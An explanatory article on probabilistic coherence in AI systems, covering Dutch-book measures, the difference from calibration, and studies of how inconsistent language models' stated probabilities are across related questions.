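# Coherent by design or repaired afterwards: two ways to make an AI's probabilities consistent

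## What is probabilistic coherence, and where can it be imposed?

A set of probabilities is coherent when a single probability distribution could have produced every number in it. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain is incoherent, because the two must add up to 100%, and we can tell this before knowing whether it rains. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the idea in the 1920s and 1930s as a standard for human degrees of belief. It now matters in practice for AI because language models and similar systems supply probabilities on request, often answering each question in isolation.

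Designers can build a system whose answers cannot conflict, or they can let a model learn freely and then either correct its probabilities or train it to contradict itself less.

Suppose three firms, A, B and C, bid for a contract, and exactly one will win. A language model is asked in three separate conversations how likely each firm is to win, and it returns 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.3 for C. Each number is plausible on its own, but they add up to 1.2, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot sum to more than 1. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) cites a real case, an audit of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. When the auditors asked about three mutually exclusive labels one at a time, the answers summed to 1.14 on average.

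### Credences, worlds and joint distributions

A credence is the probability a system assigns to a statement, as measured by a stated method. The definition includes this method, called the elicitation, because different methods can get different numbers from the same model. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compares three. The first asks the model to state a number. The second asks it whether an answer is true or false, then divides the probability it gives to the word "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". The third draws sixteen answers to the same question and calculates what fraction agree in meaning. This last method reveals a credence only if the spread of a model's answers reflects its uncertainty about the world, an assumption that Matta and colleagues say is usually left unstated.

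Small changes in a question's format can also change the probability a model gives. Kato reports that Jev's documentation once included a question that received 0.22 when the user asked for a single probability, but 0.01 for "yes" when the user posed it as a choice between yes and no. A later revision removed the example. "The model's credence" in that statement could mean either number unless the writer names the method used to obtain it.

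A possible world is one logically allowed assignment of true or false to all the statements in question. Three statements have eight assignments, but exactly one firm wins, so only three are possible: A wins, B wins, or C wins. A joint distribution gives each possible world a probability, with a total of 1. A statement's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where it is true. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, define coherence this way: credences are coherent if some probability distribution over the worlds gives every statement exactly the credence it received. No such distribution exists for the three bids, because it would have to give the three worlds probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

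Coherent probabilities must satisfy inequalities as well as equalities. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) illustrates the difference with the weather. The credences in "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must add up to the credence in "rainy", which is an equality. If a model gives 0.6 to warm, 0.7 to rainy and 0.2 to both at once, no equality relates these three numbers. They are still incoherent, because they imply a probability of 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.1 that it is warm or rainy, and a probability can't exceed 1.

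Whether answers are coherent also depends on which questions are asked. If the user had asked only about A and B, the answers 0.5 and 0.4 would have been coherent, leaving 0.1 for C. The conflict appears only when the user also asks about C. Coherent answers to a few questions are therefore weak evidence that the next answer will be consistent with them.

"Coherent" also has another meaning, which is set aside here. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calls a model coherent when its current predictions agree with those it expects to make, on average, after learning from new data. This meaning concerns how a model updates, so a model whose credences in the three bids sum to exactly 1 today can still be incoherent in this sense.

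### Sure loss

The classical way to detect incoherence treats each credence as a price. A credence of 0.5 in "A wins" becomes a price of 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if A wins and nothing otherwise. If a trader sells the model one ticket on each firm, the model pays 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2. Exactly one firm wins, so the trader pays out 1 and keeps 0.2 whichever firm it is. Each ticket has a stake of 1, so the profit per unit of total stake is 0.2 / 3, or about 0.067. The model is sure to lose, and philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If the credences had summed to less than 1, the trader would have bought the tickets instead.

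De Finetti's theorem turns this trick into a complete test. For any finite collection of statements, credences are safe from a sure loss if and only if some joint distribution fits them. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, stresses that this holds in both directions, so credences that pass cannot fail any further test of coherence on the same answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman with independently proving in 1955 that credences that obey the axioms of probability are safe from such bets.

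If a joint distribution fits the prices, no combination of tickets can guarantee a loss. Each ticket's price equals its expected payoff under that distribution, so any combination has an expected profit of zero, and a profit that averages zero cannot be negative in every world.

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), a post on the blog M-Phi, explains the other direction geometrically. Each world is a point: (1,0,0) if A wins, (0,1,0) if B wins, (0,0,1) if C wins. The coherent sets of credences are all the weighted averages of these points, which here form a triangle with the worlds at its corners. The model's answers, (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), lie off the triangle. The nearest point on it is about (0.433, 0.333, 0.233), and the arrow from there to the model's answers has three equal components of about 0.067. Using these components as stakes gives the losing book, which consists of equal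 bets on A, B and C. The same construction works for any incoherent set of credences. The credences lie farther in the arrow's direction than the nearest coherent point, and no world does, so the bets pay out less than their price in every world.

That settles whether a sure loss exists but leaves open how bad the incoherence is. Once a guaranteed profit exists, a trader can make it as large as they like by multiplying every stake, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) accordingly treats a Dutch book as a yes-or-no diagnostic. To get a degree, one has to cap the total stake. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, do so with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly:

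$$\ell_\infty(p) \;=\; \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\;\; \min_{j=1,\dots,m}\;\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

There are $n$ statements and $m$ possible worlds. The number $p_i$ is the model's credence in statement $i$. The entry $M_{ij}$ is 1 if statement $i$ is true in world $j$ and 0 if it is false. The trader chooses the stakes $b_i$, positive to buy a ticket and negative to sell one, and the condition under "max" holds their total size to 1. Each term $b_i(M_{ij} - p_i)$ is the trader's profit on one bet in world $j$, and the sum is the profit on the whole book. The minimum is the profit in the world that suits the trader least, so it is the amount the book guarantees, and the maximum is the best guarantee that any book achieves. It is zero exactly when the credences are coherent. For the three bids, the best book sells a third of a ticket on each firm and guarantees 0.067. (The program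 is easy once someone has listed the worlds, but that list can grow very long as statements multiply.)

Andrews and Sarkar show that the same number can also be defined without betting, as the smallest $d$ for which the credences can be made coherent by changing each by at most $d$. Lowering each of the three answers by 0.067 makes them sum to 1, and they can't be made coherent if every change is smaller than that.

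A worked example uses stock returns, measured in standard deviations. One model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two parts sum to 0.7833, less than the whole. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole earns 0.011 whatever the stock does.

The bets are not strong evidence that an incoherent agent will lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such an agent can decline to bet, and that a generous bookmaker could reverse the same bets and hand the agent a sure gain. No one trades against the language models in these tests either. The bets are a way to measure incoherence, which usually causes harm in more ordinary ways. Kato describes software that sends a customer's message to billing when the probability of a refund request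 passes a threshold, and to first-line support when the probability of any other request does. If the two probabilities sum to 1.19, as those of a question and its negation did in Jev's documentation, both rules can fire on one message.

### Calibration and accuracy are different things

Coherence is different from both calibration and accuracy. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Accuracy is how close stated probabilities are to the actual outcomes. It is usually measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), where lower is better.

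A forecaster who says 30% every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated but useless to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The forecaster's average Brier score is 0.21, while someone who knew each day's weather in advance would score 0. Matta and colleagues give a similar example for language models, in which a system reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish a reliable answer from a guess. Such a system can also be incoherent, because with an overall accuracy of 60% it would assign 0.6 to each of two rival answers to the same question.

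In the contract example, a second model could give C a credence of 1 and A and B a credence of 0, which is perfectly coherent. If B wins, that model's three Brier scores sum to 2, while those for the incoherent answers 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 sum to 0.70, so the incoherent model was much closer to the truth. Andrews and Sarkar note that a model that puts all its credence on one outcome always passes a coherence test. Reason and colleagues, writing about coherence over time, say that making a model's predictions agree "removes inconsistency, not inaccuracy."

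A model can be calibrated on every question and still be incoherent on every input. In a counterexample from Kato, an event happens half the time. A predictor answers "will it happen?" with 1 when it will and 0 when it won't. It always answers "will it fail to happen?" with 0.5, which matches the frequency. Both sets of answers are calibrated, but each pair sums to 0.5 or 1.5 when it should sum to 1.

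The one firm link between calibration and coherence is Kato's proof that if the answers to every question are calibrated, the average answers must be coherent. An average total of 1.14 for three exclusive labels therefore shows that at least one of the three probabilities is miscalibrated on those data, and the auditors could know this without having any correct labels. Coherent averages do not show that the answers are calibrated, since a total of exactly 1 is compatible with any amount of error.

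### Where a designer can intervene

A designer can impose coherence in the way a system computes its answers, in its training, or on the finished answers.

Coherence is built in when it holds for every input because of how the system computes. In the simplest case, the system answers one question with three options, A, B and C, and the network ends with a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The credences in A, B and C then sum to 1 even if the network has learned nothing. More complex rules need other methods, such as a constraint layer, which is a final network layer that gives zero probability to outputs that break a stated rule. Another method is a probabilistic program, which is code that describes how the facts could have arisen at random, so that every answer comes from one joint distribution.

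Training can reduce incoherence without ruling it out. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that standard training scores each answer on its own, so it does not penalize the model for conflicts between answers. They propose scoring related answers together and list several ways to do it: imposing a hard constraint on the model's parameters, adding a penalty to the ordinary training objective, or pulling the model toward the closest distribution that satisfies the rule. Andrews suggests the sure-loss program as the penalty, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also builds a training objective from Dutch books. In the running example, a training step would collect all three answers, compute 0.067, and adjust the network to shrink it. The ordinary objective must stay in place because a model that gave every firm a third on every contract would get a perfect coherence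 score. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) points out that a penalty gives no guarantee about the answers the network produces after training.

Repair changes a model's output but not the model itself. It replaces 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 with a coherent set, most often by projection, which means moving to the nearest coherent set under a chosen distance. Squared distance gives 0.433, 0.333 and 0.233, while dividing each number by 1.2 gives 0.417, 0.333 and 0.25, which is equally coherent. Predd and colleagues proved that the squared-distance projection lowers the total Brier score whichever firm wins.

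These categories overlap in practice, because a projection can be built into a network as a layer. *Pinet* (2025) describes a layer that can be added to any network to project its raw output onto the allowed set, so the final output satisfies the constraints. The paper is about constraints in general, but its method covers many convex sets, and the coherent credences form a convex set. *HardNet++* (2026) explains why the correction should be part of the network during training. A network trained without it learns to make its raw output good, and correcting that output afterwards can make it worse. If the correction is differentiable, training can backpropagate the error through it and improve the corrected answer directly. According to *Only Project Once* (2026), recent methods do use repair procedures in this way.

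So the same projection counts as repair when someone applies it to a finished model's answers, and as built-in coherence when the system runs it as its own last step on every input. Either way, it needs all the related answers at once. If a language model receives the three questions about the contract in separate conversations, no layer has access to all three answers (0.5, 0.4 and 0.3), so someone has to collect the answers first or ask the questions together.

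## How incoherent are the probabilities that current models state?

When a language model is asked related questions in separate conversations, the probabilities it gives are rarely exactly consistent, and the size of the inconsistency varies greatly with the model and the question. On the newest test, the inconsistency averages one or two percentage points for the most coherent models and about six for the least coherent. In another recent test, one model was about twenty points from coherence.

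### Two routes to one probability

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models in October 2026 against the law of total probability. If $z$ runs over the possible states of some hidden fact, coherent credences satisfy

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

where $P(X \mid z)$ is the probability of $X$ supposing that $z$ holds. There are therefore two routes to the same number. We can ask for $P(X)$ outright, or ask for the pieces on the right and add them up.

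In one item, three invented news sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the model sees each source's track record. The hidden fact is whether one of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. The Gazette is careful with probability 0.258, in which case the chance of closure is 0.114, and careless with probability 0.742, in which case it is 0.374. The correct probability of closure is the weighted average of these two chances, 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked the model each of the five questions in a separate call, so no answer could influence another.

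The residual is the gap between the two routes in log-odds:

$$r = \ln\frac{P(X)}{1-P(X)} \;-\; \ln\frac{D}{1-D}$$

Here $D$ is the total of the model's own pieces. If the pieces totalled 0.307 but the model answered 0.40 when asked directly, the residual would be 0.41. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Log-odds magnify differences near 0% and 100%, so a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%.

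Every model answered the same 1,590 prompts. The table gives the average absolute residual and other measures explained below. An asterisk marks a persistent residual whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Model | Mean residual | In percentage points | Persistent residual | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08* | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
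| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27* | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28* | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35* | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The data cannot separate the top two models from each other, or the bottom three.

These averages mix easy items with hard ones. On the artificial items that give every number, and so require only calculation, no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055. Residuals were larger on claims made of several linked parts, especially when the records described reliability only in words such as "almost always". On those items the mean residual was 0.80 for Haiku, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Verbal descriptions alone do not explain this, because Haiku and Gemini stayed near 0.1 on fault-diagnosis items that also used words instead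 of numbers.

The same models passed simpler checks. Their probabilities for the states of the hidden fact summed to 1 with a median error of 0.02 or less. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most of the models it tested on mutually exclusive outcomes and on outcomes where one implies another. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement summed to 1 almost perfectly. Apart from isolated slips, the models in Potash's test failed only on questions that depend on something they had to infer.

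On one of Potash's items, DeepSeek answered all the component questions correctly but got the final probability wrong. The item gives counts for 300 batteries and asks how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone imposed slow charging on it. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is exactly the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Most of those came from the older production line, whose batteries lasted better on slow charging. Combining DeepSeek's component answers gives the correct figure, 0.605.

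### Unsteady answers and standing contradictions

A gap between two answers may be noise rather than incoherence. To check, Potash asked 60 of the items in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". An item's residual will change sign between wordings if the model is coherent but noisy, and keep the same sign if the model is incoherent.

The calculation has two steps. The spread of an item's residuals across wordings, averaged over items, estimates the variance of the noise, $\sigma^2$. Potash then averages each item's three residuals, squares the result, takes the mean over items and subtracts $\sigma^2/3$, the noise that survives an average of three. The square root of what remains is the persistent residual. (It can exceed the mean residual, as it does for DeepSeek, because squaring gives extra weight to the few items where a model is badly off.)

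GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual and similar noise, but GLM's persistent residual is 0.11 and Gemini's is 0.28. Averaging several answers should therefore remove most of GLM's incoherence but leave much of Gemini's. This difference is only suggestive, because the estimates rest on 83 cases and the two intervals overlap. Haiku's direct answers tend to be higher than the sum of its answers for the pieces, and Gemini's tend to be lower, but these tendencies are small compared with how much the persistent residual varies between items, so no fixed correction would help much.

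More reasoning did not go with more coherence. The two most coherent models wrote the least before answering, and DeepSeek wrote about forty times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. That comparison is loose because the models come from different developers and ran at different effort settings. A better one is between different wordings of the same question. Wordings that drew more reasoning did not have smaller residuals. The correlations lay between −0.08 and 0.13, and every interval included zero. Going from no written reasoning to some may still improve coherence. When Matta and colleagues told a small Llama model to think step by step, its average violation of the product rule for two-step questions fell from 0.244 to 0.144.

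### Does a large residual mean a wrong answer?

Every item has a known correct probability, so Potash could compare coherence with accuracy. Within each of the seven models, answers with larger residuals tended to be further from the correct probability, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large on items with residuals above 0.5 as on items where the two routes agreed to within 0.1.

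Part of this link is arithmetic, because the residual is the error of the direct answer minus the error of the total, both in log-odds. Its size therefore cannot exceed the combined size of the two errors. If the residual is 0.5, the direct answer or the total must be off by at least 0.25.

Arithmetic does not settle how often a model makes the same mistake by both routes, in which case the errors cancel and the residual is small. Shared mistakes seem to be common. Where GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with itself to within 0.1, its direct answers still missed the truth by 0.25 on average, about three times its mean residual. (Some of that error is unavoidable, because "almost always" does not pin down a number.)

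It is also impossible to tell from a large residual which answer to keep. On Gemini's 25 most incoherent cases, the direct answer was usually worse, with an average error of 1.68 against 1.25 for the total of the pieces. Haiku's direct answer was usually better, with an average error of 0.89 against 1.41, and so was DeepSeek's. GLM's two answers were equally wrong. Switching to the total whenever the two answers disagreed would therefore make only some models more accurate, and would make others less so.

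### Credences read from inside the network

Potash's test relies on the numbers that models state. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) instead uses probes, small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. For each statement, the probe gives one probability that it is true, one that it is false and one that it is neither. Statements about invented things, such as cities that don't exist, are neither. The study covered twelve open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

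The main question was how well a belief holds up next to the model's other beliefs. A model might give equal credence to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief that Oslo is in Norway the more fragile of the two. A belief's graded stability is the fraction of statements, among those the model does not reject, that leave the belief with enough probability when supposed true. Typical scores were 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for medical facts and 0.74 for word definitions. Among beliefs of similar strength, the less stable ones moved more when challenged in conversation in 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic, though most of the individual effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

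Dies and colleagues tested coherence by taking the probabilities for a statement P, a statement x, and the conditional "Given x, P", nine numbers in all, and checking whether one joint distribution could have produced them. At most 0.21% of pairs passed for any combination of model and topic. This pass rate makes the models look more incoherent than they are, because a pair has to satisfy four inequalities at once and missing one even slightly counts as failure. The distance to the nearest coherent set is more informative. Its median was 1.5 percentage points per number for cities, 5.2 for medicine and 6.2 for definitions.

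Some of this incoherence may come from the probes rather than the models. A weaker type of probe produced less coherent probabilities on the same models.

### Bets on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar applied their sure-loss measure to forecasts of a stock's next-day return. Four ranges of return combine into fourteen events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. Fifteen models received sixty days of past returns for each of 100 stock-date pairs and gave a probability for each event in a separate session.

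The average guaranteed profit per unit of stake ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's typical set of answers coherent would have required changing at least one probability by about 20 percentage points. The models differed far less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216 (always answering 0.5 would score 0.25). But ranking the models by coherence and by accuracy gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

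All the follow-up experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, which the authors had chosen because it looked unusually coherent in early trials. Even there, coherence was easy to disturb:

- When they added events that linked two stocks, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024, more than its whole baseline value. Adding events can never lower the measure, so they also compared sets of equal size, and closer logical links still raised it.
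- Irrelevant remarks raised it too, in the worst cases about tenfold. One of them was "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way."
- Naming the company and adding a news headline made the forecasts less coherent. A table of past frequencies made them more coherent, but an instruction to count those frequencies and start from them had the opposite effect.

Repeating the questions did little to reduce the incoherence, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five rounds. The incoherence was mostly the persistent kind that Potash describes. It nearly disappeared when a single query covered all fourteen events.

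A low incoherence score can also result from extreme answers. Matta and colleagues asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model for its confidence in its answers to two-step questions, and to the second step alone once it had the answer to the first. Confidence in the full question should not exceed confidence in the second step. The model's stated confidences broke this rule only 4.9% of the time, but mainly because nearly all of them were close to 1. When the researchers instead measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers, the rate was 31%. The stated confidences also summed to about 6 on average across the different answers the model gave to one question, when they should sum to no more than 1. To avoid the problem of extreme answers, Potash kept only items whose correct probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

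### Are larger models more coherent?

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, found a strong relation with size. For two rival hypotheses $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence $x$, the theorem requires

$$\log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} \;=\; \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}$$

The left side is how much the evidence changes the model's probabilities, and the right side is how much it should change them. Both come from the probabilities that a model gives to pieces of text. For example, a comparison could use the names of two novelists as completions of "My favourite author is", before and after a remark about a taste for subtle irony. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two sides over 6,460 comparisons. Across models from five families, it rose with the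 logarithm of the number of parameters (a correlation of 0.906). It also rose with scores on four of six standard capability tests.

This is weaker evidence of coherence than it looks, because a correlation ignores scale. A model whose credences always moved half as far as they should could score a perfect 1. Every model's credences moved too little. In the best case tabulated, a Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters, the shift was 0.48 of the required one. The study used a correlation because a measure based on errors gives a perfect score to a model that assigns every word the same probability. But the correlation can rise while the credences stay far from coherent. The study also included only models with up to about 15 billion parameters and no training beyond text prediction.

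Later work does not show that larger models are generally more coherent. Matta and colleagues found no clear relation between size and most of their coherence measures across nine models, and Dies and colleagues found none between size and belief stability. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, an open model from August 2025 was the most coherent, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The first tests, and the link with accuracy

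Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, ran one of the earlier tests, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2. They asked about 24 pairs of events, half about the weather and half about politics, and combined the answers into expressions that must equal zero, such as

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

The deviations followed a pattern also found in human subjects. Expressions with equal numbers of plus and minus terms came out near zero, while those with more plus terms came out too high. The paper suggests that each answer is a compromise between the model's underlying estimate and a prior centred on one half. Every answer then contains the same small constant, which cancels in a balanced expression and adds up in an unbalanced one. On this account, the credences in our three bidders would sum to more than 1, while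 those in a statement and its negation would still sum to 1, because the pulls towards one half offset each other. Larger models deviated less, but none was coherent.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) widened the test to ten rules and real forecasting questions, some scraped from prediction platforms and others generated from news articles. Its inconsistency score is the profit a trader could guarantee by trading against the forecasts under a particular market rule. The last two columns show how strongly forecasters' inconsistency on each check correlates with their Brier scores. A high positive figure means less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

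| Check | What coherent answers satisfy | Scraped questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
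| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) P(B) + P(A given not B) P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

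Violations were common even in o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models. It failed the negation check 58% of the time on scraped questions. A failure means an error at least as bad as giving a statement a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6.

The figure of 0.92 is the highest of ten, and Paleka and colleagues say that their selection of forecasters was limited. A single correlation can also depend heavily on the scoring method. Paleka and colleagues also scored the same forecasts by how far they strayed from those of a coherent forecaster who estimates by random sampling. On scraped questions, the correlation for expected evidence, the rule that Potash tests, rose from 0.20 to 0.77 with this second score. The results for the two conditional checks are more convincing because their correlations stayed at 0.69 or above on both sets of questions and with both scores.

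They may do better for a simple reason. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not the 0.5 it would answer. The three checks it passes are among those that track accuracy poorly on the news questions.

Stronger models may also just be better at everything. The same forecasters' Brier scores correlated with their error rates on MMLU, a general exam, at 0.55 on scraped questions and 0.38 on news questions. For the ten consistency checks together, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. These are only slightly higher, and MMLU does not test consistency, so most of the correlation could reflect general ability. Andrews and Sarkar's 0.91 is open to the same doubt. Some of their models were also trained on data from after the stock returns,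 which may have inflated their accuracy.

Potash's correlations avoid this problem because they compare answers from a single model. But a hard question can produce both a large residual and a large error. Residuals can still help someone choose which answers to double-check, but the correlations don't show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues tried to improve accuracy this way with a system called ArbitrageForecaster, it did not reliably improve.

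## What does a structured answer format guarantee?

The easiest way to build in coherence is to restrict the form of the answer. A model that has to divide 100% among listed options cannot give them a total of 120%. But this only guarantees coherence within a single question, and the model's answers to different questions can still conflict.

### Three formats that always add up

The most common format is a softmax over listed options. The network computes a score $s_i$ for each option and converts the scores into probabilities:

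$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the scores are.

A schema does the same for a language model that writes out its probabilities. The model fills in a form with one number per option, and software either rejects the form if the numbers don't sum to 1 or divides each number by their total.

Answer counting sets the credence in each answer to its share of the sampled answers. If 8 of 16 sampled answers name firm A, 5 name B and 3 name C, the credences are 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19. Precise credences require many samples, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) estimates about 100 samples for a precision of 0.10 and 10,000 for 0.01.

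In all three formats, the probability of "A or B" is coherent with the rest if the user gets it by adding two of the credences. If the user asks the model "Will A or B win?" instead, that is a new question. The model produces a new answer, and the format only ensures that the new "yes" and "no" sum to 1. (Rules that link separate outputs need something more, such as a constraint layer.)

### Ten questions about one item

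Li and colleagues measured how much answers to different questions conflict. They mainly studied Jev, and *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) explains that it answers fixed types of questions about a text. Jev gives a probability of "yes" for a yes/no question and a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question.

The study used 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applies. For 100 items, the labels were whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For the other 60, they were whether passages from a medical paper support a positive, negative or inconclusive answer to a research question. Li and colleagues asked ten questions about each item, each in a separate request. For each label, they asked whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. The tenth question was multiple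 choice. Probability theory fixes how the ten answers must relate, so one can check their consistency without knowing the correct label.

For comparison, they put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. They measured its credences both from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer and by asking it to write the two probabilities in a form. Software rescaled each pair to sum to 1, which guaranteed that each answer was coherent on its own. The table shows the average size of the coherence violations between answers. X, Y and Z stand for the three labels.

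| What coherent answers satisfy | Jev | Qwen, first word |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) + P(not X) = 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| P(X) + P(Y or Z) = 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| P(X) + P(Y) + P(Z) = 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| P(Y or Z) = P(Y) + P(Z) | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| P(not X) = P(Y or Z) | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| P(X) is the same in yes/no and multiple-choice form | 0.091 | 0.131 |

Qwen's written probabilities, which the researchers collected only for the first rule, missed it by 0.122. The two readings of Qwen also erred in opposite directions, so much of the incoherence comes from how the probabilities were elicited. Judged by its first word, Qwen answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, while its written probabilities leaned towards "yes" for both.

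Jev's lead on negation held up under several checks, including one limited to pairs where the two models gave similar probabilities to the plain statement (a violation of 0.028 for Jev against 0.257 for the language model). The variation in Jev's answers to identical requests would produce a violation of only 0.013. The comparison is still narrow because it covers one language model, running without written reasoning, and one wording for each type of question. Jev's answers to "not X" and "Y or Z", which describe the same event, differed by about as much as its negation error, so some of that error may be sensitivity to wording in general.

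Jev's yes/no answers for the three single labels summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Exactly one label applies, so coherent answers must average 1/3, but Jev's averaged 0.380. This excess of about 0.047 appears once in a negation pair but three times in the sum over labels, so the negation test makes Jev look better. The multiple-choice format hides the excess because those answers always sum to 1.

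The multiple-choice and yes/no formats give different credences for the same label, even when each set of credences sums to 1. When Li and colleagues divided the three yes/no answers by their total, the results differed from the multiple-choice answers by 0.096 on average, slightly more than before the division. Jev's developer warns users not to apply a threshold chosen for one format to the other.

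### The same options in a longer list

Even in the multiple-choice format, the probabilities depend on which options the user lists. Suppose a model is given a list of three firms and puts the odds between A and B at 5 to 4. If the user adds a fourth firm that has no chance, those odds should stay the same. Choice theorists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Coherence also requires it when the options exclude one another, because the odds compare the same two probabilities in both lists.

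Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested this in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* with almost 300,000 calls to Jev. Most items were short messages, such as queries to a bank, that Jev had to sort by what the user wanted. For each message, the researchers asked Jev to choose between the correct label and its strongest rival, and then added other options.

Every kind of added option moved the odds by more than noise would. A news topic unrelated to the message still shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23, though it received at most 0.1% of the probability. Similar labels usually shifted them more, and with 255 options the shift was about 1. A shift of 0.3 turns a probability of 0.70 into 0.63 or 0.76, and a shift of 1 turns it into 0.46 or 0.86. The measured shifts come from close cases, which were about a quarter of the items. Over all the bank queries, adding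 one option changed Jev's top choice only 5 or 6% of the time, unless the new option was a paraphrase of the rival.

In a softmax, the ratio of the probabilities of options A and B is $e^{s_A - s_B}$, which depends only on their two scores. Adding another option can therefore change the ratio only by changing those scores. Rajput and colleagues infer that Jev reads the whole list and scores each option in light of the others, though Jev's architecture is not public.

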